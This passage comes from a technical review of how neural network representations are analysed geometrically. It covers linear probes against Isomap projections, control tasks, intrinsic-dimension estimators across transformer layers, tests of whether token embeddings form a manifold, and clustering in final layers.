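With 10,000 training tokens, this gives an R² of about 0.99 for 128 bins and 0.87 for 1,024 bins. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality, probably because the model learns about a bin only from sequences that include it. With 10,000 tokens, each bin appears about 78 times on average if there are 128 bins, but only about 10 times if there are 1,024. Making the embeddings wider than about eight dimensions helped little.

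The probe may inflate scores for small vocabularies, because Liu and colleagues describe fitting and scoring it on the same tokens. With 32-dimensional embeddings, as in these experiments, random embeddings would give an R² of about 0.5 for 64 bins and 0.03 for 1,024. Overfitting could therefore roughly halve the measured error at 64 bins. The formula predicts a 40-fold difference in error between those two vocabularies, so most of the effect of vocabulary size is probably real.

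The formula comes from vocabularies of 64 to 1,024 bins and shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond that range. With 7,000 bins, the gains slowed markedly as the data grew towards 100 million tokens. Using fewer bins, however, makes predictions coarser. Liu and colleagues suggest feeding the model continuous coordinates instead, which would put the map in the input so that the model doesn't have to learn it.

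### What probes find and projections miss

A probe is trained on labels, such as the true column of each location, to find directions that predict them. It can find a variable even when that variable accounts for almost none of the variation between activations. Isomap needs no labels, but it shows only the variables that contribute most to the distances between activations.

For example, suppose each activation has three coordinates:

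(*u*, *v*, 0.1*c*)

Here *c* is the column of a place, from 0 to 3, and *u* and *v* are unrelated to position. Both *u* and *v* run from 1 to 20, and each of their 400 combinations gives one point, with a random value of *c*. A probe that ignores *u* and *v* and multiplies the third coordinate by 10 recovers the column perfectly, so R² is 1, but the column accounts for only 0.02% of the total variance.

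If Isomap links all pairs closer than 1.5, every point is linked to its immediate neighbours in the sheet formed by *u* and *v*, including diagonal ones. The values of *c* don't affect which points are linked, and they change link lengths by less than 5%. The map is a square sheet, and if we colour the points by column, the colours are scattered at random. Someone who saw only this map would conclude that the layer contains no information about columns.

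A trained network can report two features correctly even when one accounts for far more of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one complex. Its last layer read both features linearly and correctly. In the activations just before that layer, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and no visible trace of the complex one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when a related network learned three or four simple features, the complex one appeared only in the fifth or sixth component.

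A linear probe and Isomap would probably give different impressions of the Manhattan model. At layer 6, a linear probe predicts the latitude and longitude of intersections with an R² of 0.988. At layer 18, however, the activations group intersections mainly by their legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted them into 104 clusters, which scored 0.57 for agreement with legal moves and 0.19 for agreement with geographical areas, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. For 61% of intersections, the nearest other intersection in activation space allowed exactly the same moves. Isomap's neighbourhood graph would therefore link many intersections that are far apart in the city.

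One can check whether a variable dominates the activations by running the probe in reverse, to predict the activations from the variable. In the example above, the reverse probe's R² would be close to zero. In the grid-walker study, three numbers (the two averaged coordinates and the logarithm of the number of steps) predicted the activations after the first attention layer with an R² of 0.86 to 0.99. Position and time account for most of the variation in those activations, so a projection should show them. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, predicted moves equally well, but the same three numbers explained only part of their activations.

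Probes are also limited as tests of continuity because they find only variables that the experimenter thought of, whereas Isomap can reveal an unexpected ring. As with the emotions, a high probe score also doesn't rule out gaps in the representation.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. An activation in GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, so with only 365 dates, a linear probe can usually fit any labels exactly, even random ones. Testing on new examples helps, unless they repeat the words in the training examples.

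Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing each probe with one trained on a meaningless version of the task. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. Only a probe that memorises words can learn this. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

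| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's tiny advantage on the real task is therefore no reason to prefer it. The control can also change which layer looks better. In ELMo, an early language model, the linear probe was slightly more accurate at the first layer than at the second (97.2% against 96.6%). But selectivity was higher at the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first.

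*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the target coordinates ten times and measured how far the error on the real coordinates fell below the average error on the shuffled ones. A similar test on a 4 by 4 grid could use a single shuffled arrangement of the 16 places throughout. If the representations of each place form a tight cluster, a linear probe can usually fit the shuffled arrangement as well as the real one, because 16 points in hundreds of dimensions rarely constrain the probe. An R² of 0.93 could then mean only that the layer distinguishes the places, without arranging them as a map.

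A stricter test leaves whole places out of the probe's training. Beckmann and colleagues left out a fifth of Manhattan's intersections, and the R² of 0.988 is for those. The same test on an untrained network gave 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude, so about half of the apparent map required no learning. The untrained network probably scored this high because the researchers represented each intersection by its average activation over many rides, and rides through nearby intersections tend to share starting points, goals and moves.

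### Whether the model uses the map

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may ignore it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model trained to count objects. Probes could recover the count from the objects' tokens in the final layer, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. Replacing them in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there.

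Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information that a probe reads by removing that information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that used this method and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor measure of how much the model relied on the information.

Maps can go unused in the same way. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models random walks over grids of unrelated words. As the walk grew longer, distances between the words' activations came to match distances on the grid. The models continued the walk well when their answer directly followed it, but much worse when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although the map was about equally good in both cases.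 They also struggled to learn rules such as "go two places down" from examples. Accuracy was much higher when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule itself doesn't fully explain the failure.

Later maze research found evidence that the models use their internal maps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues had seen only that the wall probes and the model's performance improved at the same points in training, which they considered incomplete evidence. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on similar models and found features for individual connections in the maze. Switching a feature on or off changed the model's path as if the maze had changed, though switching features on worked better. In one model, each connection involved a general feature as well as a specific one, which the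 researchers suggest is why earlier attempts to change the represented maze along a single probe direction had failed.

Beckmann and colleagues ran a similar test with taxi routes in Manhattan. They subtracted the average activation for the taxi's current intersection and added the average for another intersection one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would reach the goal from the new location, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. Editing along the probe's directions worked at most 59% of the time, so the best direction for reading a location isn't necessarily the best one for changing it. These edits show that the model uses its representation of individual intersections, but Beckmann and colleagues didn't test whether it uses latitude and longitude.

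## Intrinsic dimension that rises and falls with depth

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points varies locally. Estimating it requires no labels, unlike training a probe. In most large transformers, the estimates rise in the early layers, peak in the first two thirds of the network and then fall. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that representations become steadily smoother with depth, although dimension and continuity are different properties. According to a 2026 critique, the usual estimates don't measure intrinsic dimension.

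### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

In a cloud that is locally *d*-dimensional, the number of points within a distance r of any point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling the radius doubles the number of points on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator is based on this growth. For each point *i*, it takes the ratio

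μᵢ = distance to the second-nearest neighbour / distance to the nearest neighbour

Suppose the points are scattered at random, with constant density out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to the second neighbour. The ratio exceeds x if the nearest neighbour falls in a smaller ball with 1/x of the radius, which has (1/x)^d of the volume. So

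P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

This is a Pareto distribution, with density d·x^(−d−1). If we treat the N ratios as independent, their log-likelihood is

N log d − (d + 1) Σ log μᵢ

Its derivative with respect to *d* is zero when N/d = Σ log μᵢ, which gives the estimate

d = N / Σ log μᵢ

The dimension is one divided by the average logarithm of the ratios, so an average of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), so the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a curve, but only 3.5% further in 20 dimensions. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten changes none of the ratios, which makes layers easier to compare.

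However, the formula is derived for randomly scattered points. On a perfectly even ring of 365 dates, each date's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so every logarithm is zero and the formula gives an infinite dimension for a one-dimensional ring. Noise also inflates the estimate. With the earlier example's noise of 0.01 per coordinate, the ring's estimated dimension would be well over 100, because nearby points differ mostly by noise. The estimator is better suited to large random samples of text than to calendar dates.

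Using more distant neighbours reduces the effect of noise. A newer estimator called Gride compares the distances to a point's 2k-th and k-th neighbours. The larger ball contains twice as many points, so for large k the ratio of the distances is close to 2^(1/d). If a point's 64th neighbour is 3.5% further away than its 32nd, the dimension is again about 20. But very large neighbourhoods include bends and changes in density, so researchers usually look for a range of k over which the estimate is stable.

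### Neighbour overlap

A related measure tracks how much the neighbours themselves change. The neighbour overlap between layers *l* and *m* is

overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ Aˡᵢⱼ Aᵐᵢⱼ

where Aˡᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* is one of the *k* nearest neighbours of *i* at layer *l*, and 0 otherwise. If seven of the ten nearest neighbours of "3 March" are the same at layers 5 and 6, that date contributes 0.7 to the average. With 10,000 points, random neighbours would give about 0.001.

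Isomap builds its neighbourhood graph from the same links, so the overlap shows roughly how much of the graph stays the same from one layer to the next. But a single new short circuit can still change the map.

One can also replace Aᵐ with a table of which inputs share a label. The formula then gives the fraction of each point's neighbours that have the same label as the point.

### Proteins and images

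Valeriani and colleagues applied these measures to two families of transformers. The ESM-2 models are trained to fill in missing amino acids in proteins, and the Image GPT models are trained to predict the next pixel of an image. The researchers averaged each input's activations over all its positions to get one point per protein or image at each layer.

In the protein models, the intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the layers and rose back towards its starting value at the end. In the image models, it peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, from the smallest model to the largest. In the two larger image models, it then fell, reaching about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the network, before rising to a second, lower peak.

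Neighbours changed fastest around the first peak. In the protein models, about half of each point's neighbours were new at each layer in the first 40% of the network. After that, the larger models kept over 90% of neighbours from one layer to the next, until the last layers rearranged them again. The image models changed similarly but more gradually, keeping about 70% of neighbours early on and 90% later.

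Nearest neighbours were most likely to share a label after the peak in intrinsic dimension. Proteins in the same superfamily have a common ancestor but can have very different sequences. In the low-dimensional layers, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours came from its own superfamily, even though the researchers excluded its closest relatives. In the last hidden layer, the figure was about 40%. In the largest image model, the share of neighbours showing the same kind of object peaked at 35%, about 40% of the way through the network. In both cases, the share rose and then fell with depth instead of changing steadily towards the output.

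Valeriani and colleagues compare the models to autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it. Reconstructing individual pixels or amino acids requires details that the middle layers have partly discarded. The pattern also depends on training. Before training, the largest image model had a flat dimension curve. It then developed the first peak, and later the dip and second peak.

### Language models

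In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five 32-layer language models. They drew five sets of 10,000 20-word passages from each of three text collections and recorded the activation at each passage's last token. They estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension using Gride, typically with k around 32. The estimates were on the order of 10, although the activations had 4,096 coordinates.

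In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the end, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo.

Two controls suggest that the main peak reflects something the models learned. When the words in the text were shuffled, which preserved word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak was also missing in untrained models, and in Pythia it grew during training. Attention mixes earlier words into the last token's vector in all these cases, so mixing alone can't explain the peak.

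To track changes in neighbours, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each point, it finds the nearest neighbour at layer A and looks up that neighbour's rank at layer B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank at B

A Δ near 0 means that the nearest neighbours at A are also close at B, and a Δ of 1 means that they are no closer than random points. Neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer. The peak layers also predicted fewer of the layers after them, where a layer counts as predicted if Δ ≤ 0.1. That threshold is loose for a neighbourhood graph. With 10,000 points, the nearest neighbour at one layer can be the 500th nearest at another, on average, so two layers can meet the threshold even if their graphs share few links. Cheng and colleagues also tried neighbour overlap, but it didn't give interpretable results in these models.

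Cheng and colleagues disagree with Valeriani and colleagues about where meaning emerges. Their probes for grammar and meaning nearly reached their best accuracy at the peak in intrinsic dimension, not after it. One probe detected sentences in which a random word had replaced a noun or verb. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the methods, since they trained classifiers on the last token, while Valeriani and colleagues counted neighbours among averaged activations.

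The two findings are compatible, because a trained probe can decode a variable that barely affects distances. If later layers remove other sources of variation, the same variable will start to determine which points are neighbours. Isomap depends on distances, so it could map a variable most clearly several layers after a probe first decodes it well.

Later studies also find a peak. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six models, although their activations had between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words. Every model tested had a peak in its middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second peak late in the network.

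### The running total and what each layer adds

The pattern looks less universal in the largest comparison so far. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science, grammar, and cause and effect, and estimated intrinsic dimensions from about 5 to 37. The dimension clearly rose and then fell across layers in the MLP outputs, which are added to the residual stream. In the residual stream itself, it changed more gradually and more often in a single direction.

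The intrinsic dimension of MLP outputs can change with depth very differently from that of the residual stream. Suppose an MLP adds a vector of length 1 to a residual stream vector of length 100. The added vectors could vary in 30 directions while the shape of the residual stream hardly changes. A rise and fall in the intrinsic dimension of MLP outputs is therefore weak evidence about the shape that later layers receive. The earlier result for language models doesn't have this problem, because Cheng and colleagues measured the residual stream.

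The format of the questions may also affect how intrinsic dimension changes with depth. If every prompt ends with the same words, all last-token activations start from the same embedding, so their intrinsic dimension can only increase at first. In the final layers, the model has to choose among a few answer letters, which may bring the points back together. Ordinary text has neither a shared ending nor such a small set of possible next tokens.

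Joshi and colleagues also applied the unembedding to each layer's activations to see at which layer the right answer emerged. Accuracy often jumped just after the dimension peaked. They interpret this as compression before a decision, but call the evidence correlational. Lower dimension in the last layer correlated with higher accuracy within the Llama family, but not across all the models that beat the baseline.

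### One word or the whole vocabulary

The estimate also depends on how often words repeat in the sample. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built sets of 10,000 passages ending in nouns, with 1 to 10,000 different nouns per set. Activations for the same noun tend to cluster, whatever the context. With 25 nouns and 400 passages for each, a point's 128 nearest neighbours usually share its noun, so the estimate describes how one noun's activations vary with context. Its 512 nearest neighbours must include other nouns, so the estimate starts to describe how different nouns are arranged relative to each other.

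If a sample has N passages and *n* different words, each word occurs N/n times. The change from one regime to the other begins when the neighbourhood size k equals that number:

n = N/k

The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the observed change in all eight models and at all six neighbourhood sizes.

How often words repeat in a sample can change which type of word has the higher dimension. In a natural sample, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions, so a preposition's neighbours were often the same word in another context. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

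The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so repeated words probably don't explain it. A sharp peak near the end appeared only in the samples at the border between the regimes. It arose because late layers mix different words together, which moves the estimate from one regime to the other. Some of the late peaks in other studies may have the same cause. In 10,000 passages of ordinary text, a word like "the" probably ends hundreds of them, while many other words end only one, so a single estimate can combine both regimes.

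Osman and colleagues measured this mixing by counting how many of each passage's nearest neighbours shared its noun, with the neighbourhood set to just under the number of passages per noun. The share was close to 1 in early and middle layers. In the most varied samples, it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers. An Isomap graph with few neighbours per point would therefore tend to split into one piece per word in early and middle layers, and those pieces would merge later. This partly supports the continuity hypothesis, although it concerns only groups that share a last word, and the final layers may form new groups around the predicted next token.

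### Differences between texts

A single dimension estimate per layer also hides large differences between inputs. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension around individual passages of up to 100 tokens, using each passage's 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference passages. Their main estimator uses the angles between these neighbours, measured from the middle of the neighbourhood. The angles are 0 or 180 degrees if the neighbours lie on a line, and close to 90 degrees if they spread over many dimensions.

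On average, the dimension rose from early to middle layers in Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B, then fell or levelled off. The researchers also tried to predict each passage's dimension from 46 features, such as its length and its proportions of nouns and pronouns. The table shows the R² on held-out passages, with the layer number in brackets.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
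|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.26 (2) | 0.51 (16) | 0.26 (31) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 (2) | 0.55 (14) | 0.43 (27) |
| Apertus-8B | 0.27 (2) | 0.44 (16) | 0.31 (31) |

In the early layers, passage length was the best predictor of intrinsic dimension. In the middle layers, dimension tended to be lower for passages with many common nouns and long words, as in technical writing, and higher for those with more pronouns and explicit subjects, as in stories. In the same kind of regression, a passage's surprisal under the model predicted almost nothing about its dimension when used by itself.

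Domenichelli and colleagues used a neighbourhood of 1,000 out of 15,000 points, which is hardly local. They chose it because smaller ones gave unstable results, and they acknowledge that a stable estimate isn't necessarily local. Because of the variation between texts, an Isomap map of a single layer can be faithful to technical passages but misleading about stories, and an average score for the map would hide the difference.

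### Why dimension is not continuity

Early layers add directions and replace many neighbours, and later layers remove directions. If every layer just made the cloud slightly smoother, we would expect each layer to keep most of the previous layer's neighbours. The dimension would probably only rise or only fall, for example falling as the layers discarded irrelevant detail. Cheng and colleagues conclude that processing goes through a distinct phase and isn't a gradual refinement. A study that compares only one early and one late layer could miss that phase.

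The rise and fall doesn't refute the narrower form of the hypothesis, though, which predicts fewer separate pieces and better agreement with a known variable. A ring of dates has dimension 1. If we cut it into twelve arcs and move them far apart, the dimension is still 1, because each point's nearest neighbours are on its own arc. We therefore can't use the estimate to tell a connected cloud from a clustered one. A shape can also gain dimensions without breaking apart, as when a thin ring thickens into a solid doughnut.

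Dimension affects how well a sample can reveal gaps. If N points fill a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the typical distance between neighbours is about N^(−1/d).

| Dimension | Spacing of 10,000 points | Points needed for a spacing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 1 million |
| 20 | 0.63 | 10^20 |

At a dimension of 20, neighbours are more than half the cube's width apart, even if the underlying shape has no gaps. When the dimension falls to 6 in a later layer, neighbours among the same 10,000 inputs are about a third as far apart. If points are linked when they are within a fixed fraction of the cloud's width of each other, the middle layer could split into many pieces while the later layer stays in one, only because their dimensions differ.

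The Isomap maps would also make it easy to think that continuity increases after the peak in dimension. A two-dimensional map of a 20-dimensional cloud has to misplace many points, so its residual variance will probably be high at the peak and fall afterwards. A simple precaution is to report the estimated dimension alongside the number of pieces at each layer, and to be sceptical of any change in one that closely follows the other.

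### Whether the dimension can rise at all

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rising half of the pattern is mathematically impossible if one takes the estimates literally. Most network layers are Lipschitz functions, meaning that there is a limit L to how much they can stretch distances:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

Such a function can bend, stretch or flatten a curve, but it can't turn one into a surface. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the dimension around a point can't increase from one layer to the next, even when the data lie on several disconnected manifolds. Yet estimates of the dimension rise in language models and in image networks, even for images from a single category.

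For language models, the true dimension of the representations is zero at every layer, because only finitely many prompts are possible and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

The theorem applies to neighbourhoods that shrink to nothing, but the estimates use neighbourhoods of a particular size. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a ribbon that is 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide. They are about 0.001 apart along its length, so the width hardly affects which points are neighbours, and the estimate is about 1. If a layer stretches the width 10,000-fold, the ribbon becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, although the ribbon was two-dimensional from the start. A rising estimate can therefore reflect a real change in shape without any change in the true dimension.

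Schulte and Rügamer measured distances between activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what drives the estimates. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and the estimates up. The activations also grew longer with depth, but that alone can't explain the higher estimates, because scaling doesn't affect the ratios. The activations must also spread into more directions, as they do when one adds independent noise to each point.

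The entropy of the variance followed the estimated dimension closely. If pₖ is the share of variance along the k-th principal direction, the entropy is

−Σ pₖ log pₖ

This measure is 0 if all the variance lies along one direction and about 3 if 20 directions share it equally. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the rise and fall reflects variance spreading over many directions and then concentrating in fewer. The angle-based results of Domenichelli and colleagues fit this reading, because their main estimator doesn't use ratios of distances, but its estimates still rise towards the middle layers.

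The critique applies to Isomap too. The elbow in its residual variance also estimates dimension at a particular scale, so a later elbow at a middle layer doesn't show that the manifold has gained dimensions. When a point's 1st and 64th neighbours are almost equally far away, tiny differences determine which of them the graph links to it. The links are then all about the same length, so the length of a route mostly reflects the number of steps. Repeating the analysis with different samples is most important at layers where this happens.

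### Tangent spaces from neighbours and from derivatives

Knowing the directions in which a cloud extends is more useful than counting them. At any point on a manifold, these directions form the tangent space, which is a line for a curve and a plane for a surface. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding it. One applies principal component analysis to a point's nearest neighbours at a layer. The other starts from the directions in which the input embeddings vary and calculates where the network sends them. If J is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activation with respect to the embedding, a small step *v* in the embedding moves the activation by about J*v*.

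They tested both methods in a small network whose geometry they could work out. The network received two numbers from 0 to 52 and a list of eight values, two of them nonzero. It had to add the numbers modulo 53 and reproduce the list. It represented the numbers on two circles within a four-dimensional subspace and the list in an eight-dimensional one.

The derivative method recovered the true directions almost perfectly, while the neighbour method was much noisier. The cloud has a different flat piece for each choice of which two values are nonzero, and these pieces meet, so a point's nearest neighbours can lie on a piece that extends in other directions.

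Mackey and colleagues then split each activation into a part inside the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. An activation on a circle centred on the origin is perpendicular to the tangent space, while one that represents a value by its length in a fixed direction points along the tangent space. As this predicts, keeping only the tangent part preserved the list but reduced addition to chance, and keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition but badly damaged the list. The separation was less clean when the tangent spaces were estimated from neighbours.

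Which method works better is less clear in language models, where the true tangent spaces are unknown. In OLMo-2 7B, the two methods found almost unrelated directions, with an overlap of about 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means one space contains the other. Mackey and colleagues suspect that the derivative method is inaccurate in that model. Derivatives describe small changes to embeddings that no real text produces, so the method may also miss shapes such as the ring of weekdays, which depend on how actual words relate to one another.

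Isomap can still work when tangent spaces are noisy, because it depends more on the lengths of short links than on their directions. On the noisy ring of dates, the line from one date to the next points about 89 degrees away from the ring's true direction, yet the map may still show a ring. Neighbours from another piece of the cloud are a more serious problem, since each can create a short circuit that makes separate groups look connected. Where the derivatives are reliable, an experimenter could check whether the graph stays connected without the links that point mostly outside the tangent space at both ends.

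## Final layers that separate text into clusters

Studies of how activations group together can test whether gaps close with depth, which estimates of intrinsic dimension cannot do. Some found that language models sort text into clusters in their last layers, the opposite of what the continuity hypothesis predicts. The clearest pictures of these clusters come from UMAP projections, so it matters whether methods that don't use a projection find the same clusters.

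### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the manifold hypothesis on the embedding table, which supplies the input to the first layer. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a distance *r*. On a smooth *d*-dimensional manifold, a plot of log(count) against log *r* is a straight line with slope *d*. If the slope changed significantly as *r* grew, they rejected the hypothesis at that token.

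They also tested the looser fibre bundle hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as r grows. On a long strip of paper, for example, the count grows with r² until the circle reaches the edges, and then with r. A rising slope contradicts even this hypothesis. The slope would rise around a point on a lollipop's stick, where a small ball contains only stick and a larger one also contains part of the sweet.

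The table shows how many tokens failed the manifold test at a significance level of 0.001. The third column is 0.1% of the vocabulary, and the last is the number of tokens that would pass the stricter Bonferroni threshold, 0.05 divided by the vocabulary size.

| Model | Tokens failing the test | Expected by chance | Failing at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 of 50,257 | 50 | 2 |
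| Llemma-7B | 33 of 32,016 | 32 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 of 32,016 | 32 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 54 of 50,254 | 50 | 1 |

Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing but don't explain how. If the threshold of 0.001 applies to each token separately, most of the failures could be due to chance, and only seven tokens clearly fail. Llemma and Mistral share a vocabulary but have very different lists of irregular tokens. The researchers attribute this difference to training, but chance failures would also differ between models.

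They also argue that the embeddings can't form a single manifold because their dimension varies from place to place. At small radii in GPT-2, a quarter of the dimension estimates were below about 20 and a quarter were above about 531. The variation may be real, but the high estimates are very sensitive to tiny differences in distance. In 531 dimensions, increasing the radius by 2% multiplies the number of embeddings within it by about 37,000.

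A token can also fail the test because the surface around it is smooth but sharply bent. Some tokens may fail because they are words with several meanings, such as "affect" in GPT-2 and "monitor" in Mistral.

Even a clear failure wouldn't show that the embeddings form scattered groups, because a connected shape can fail to be a manifold. The letter X is one example, since four arms meet at its centre. Separate groups can also form a manifold, as two separate circles do. The result is more a reason for caution about using Isomap at layer 0, since Isomap's accuracy guarantee assumes a manifold.

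The irregularities can persist through later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that a generic transformer carries them into its output if one collects enough output tokens. The number must be more than 2*wd*/ℓ but no more than *w*, where *w* is the context length, *d* is the dimension of a manifold containing the embeddings and ℓ is the length of the activation vectors. For GPT-2, *w* is 1,024 and ℓ is 768, so 38 tokens are enough if *d* is 14, the median estimate at large radii. If *d* is 389, the median at small radii, the condition can't be met because the required number exceeds *w*.

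### How choosing a token divides the space

At the other end of the network, the unembedding gives each token *t* a score that depends linearly on the final activation *h*:

score of *t* = wₜ · *h* + bₜ

Two tokens *t* and *u* have equal scores on the flat boundary where (wₜ − wᵤ) · *h* + bₜ − bᵤ = 0. The region where a token scores highest is therefore convex, with flat sides. If "the" scores highest at two activations, it also scores highest at every point on the straight line between them.

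The margin is the difference between the two highest scores. A margin of *m* makes the top token e^m times as likely as the runner-up. Training pushes the margin towards the log of the odds in the text. If a comma follows a phrase 70% of the time and "and" follows it the other 30%, the ideal margin is log(70/30), or 0.85. With odds of 99 to 1, it is 4.6, so activations for predictable text end up further from the boundaries.

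A gap separates the activations on either side of a boundary only if few of them lie near the boundary.

### From a diffuse cloud to separate clusters

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mohamed Mabrok looked for this structure in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He recorded the activation at every token in a sample of Wikipedia passages, which gave about 1,800 points per layer. His UMAP maps of the three larger models (GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1B) showed the progression described earlier, from a diffuse cloud to a connected one to separate clusters. In the final layer, points with large margins lay inside the clusters and points with small margins lay between them.

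The diffuse picture at layer 0 is probably misleading. Pythia's embeddings contain no information about position, so every "the" in the sample is the same point. The layer is therefore highly fragmented, made up of separate stacks of identical points. UMAP pushes points apart on the map, which may make many small stacks look like an even scatter.

A different projection of the final layer looks more continuous. Mabrok also used spectral embedding, which takes its coordinates from the slowest-varying patterns on a neighbourhood graph. He saw clusters here too, but in all six models the points followed an arc along which the margin changed smoothly. If points lie evenly along a line, with *x* running from 0 to 1, the first two coordinates are approximately cos(π*x*) and

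cos(2π*x*) = 2cos²(π*x*) − 1

which trace a parabola. An arc is therefore what one long, connected direction of variation would produce. If the graph had fallen into many unlinked pieces, each piece would have collapsed to a dot.

The margins also suggest that many points lie near the boundaries. In GPT-2, 5% of the margins were below 0.041, 25% below 0.228 and 51% below 0.5. In all six models, the share of margins below a small threshold grew roughly in proportion to the threshold. If the space along the boundaries were empty, that share would stay near zero for the smallest thresholds. The clusters in the UMAP maps may therefore each contain several token regions, with the gaps lying away from the boundaries.

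However, the margins seem too small and may not match the probabilities that the models actually output. Ordinary text has many nearly certain continuations, such as the second half of a familiar name, yet only 5% of the margins exceeded about 1.5 to 1.8, depending on the model.

### A curvature too small to be informative

Mabrok concludes that the activations lie on a smooth manifold, partly because the measured curvature was tiny. For each point, he applied principal component analysis to its nearest neighbours and calculated the share of variance outside the leading directions. This share, which would be zero on a flat surface, was around 0.00001 at every layer.

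That is implausibly flat. On a circle, a neighbourhood reaching an angle *a* to either side (in radians) leaves about *a*²/15 of the variance off the best-fitting line, so a share of 0.00001 would require a neighbourhood covering only 1.4 degrees of the circle. But 1,800 points in a 20-dimensional cube are typically about 0.7 of the cube's width apart, so these neighbourhoods can't be small compared with the cloud. The activations would also have to be almost free of noise, spreading off the surface by at most 0.3% of their spread along it.

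Using too few neighbours could explain the result. For example, any 20 points fit exactly into 19 directions, so an analysis that keeps 19 directions leaves no residual, even if the points are pure noise. Rounding errors could then look like a tiny curvature. The paper doesn't state how many neighbours or directions the analysis used.

A few very large coordinates could also dominate the variance, but they would have to be extreme. If one coordinate is much larger than the rest, a point's 20 nearest neighbours among 1,800 cover only about 1/90 of that coordinate's range, because the nearest points have similar values on it. To leave the other coordinates a share of only 0.00001 of the variance among those neighbours, the range would have to be about 100,000 times the combined spread of all the other coordinates. With three large coordinates, each range would still have to be about 2,800 times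 that spread, so too few neighbours is the more likely explanation.

It is also unclear how curvature changes with depth. The text describes it as broadly stable across layers, while a figure for the larger models plots its "decay relative to layer 1" and lists a total reduction factor. Both could be accurate if the reduction is modest, since a halving looks nearly flat on a logarithmic axis. Either way, the values are too small to determine whether later layers are smoother.

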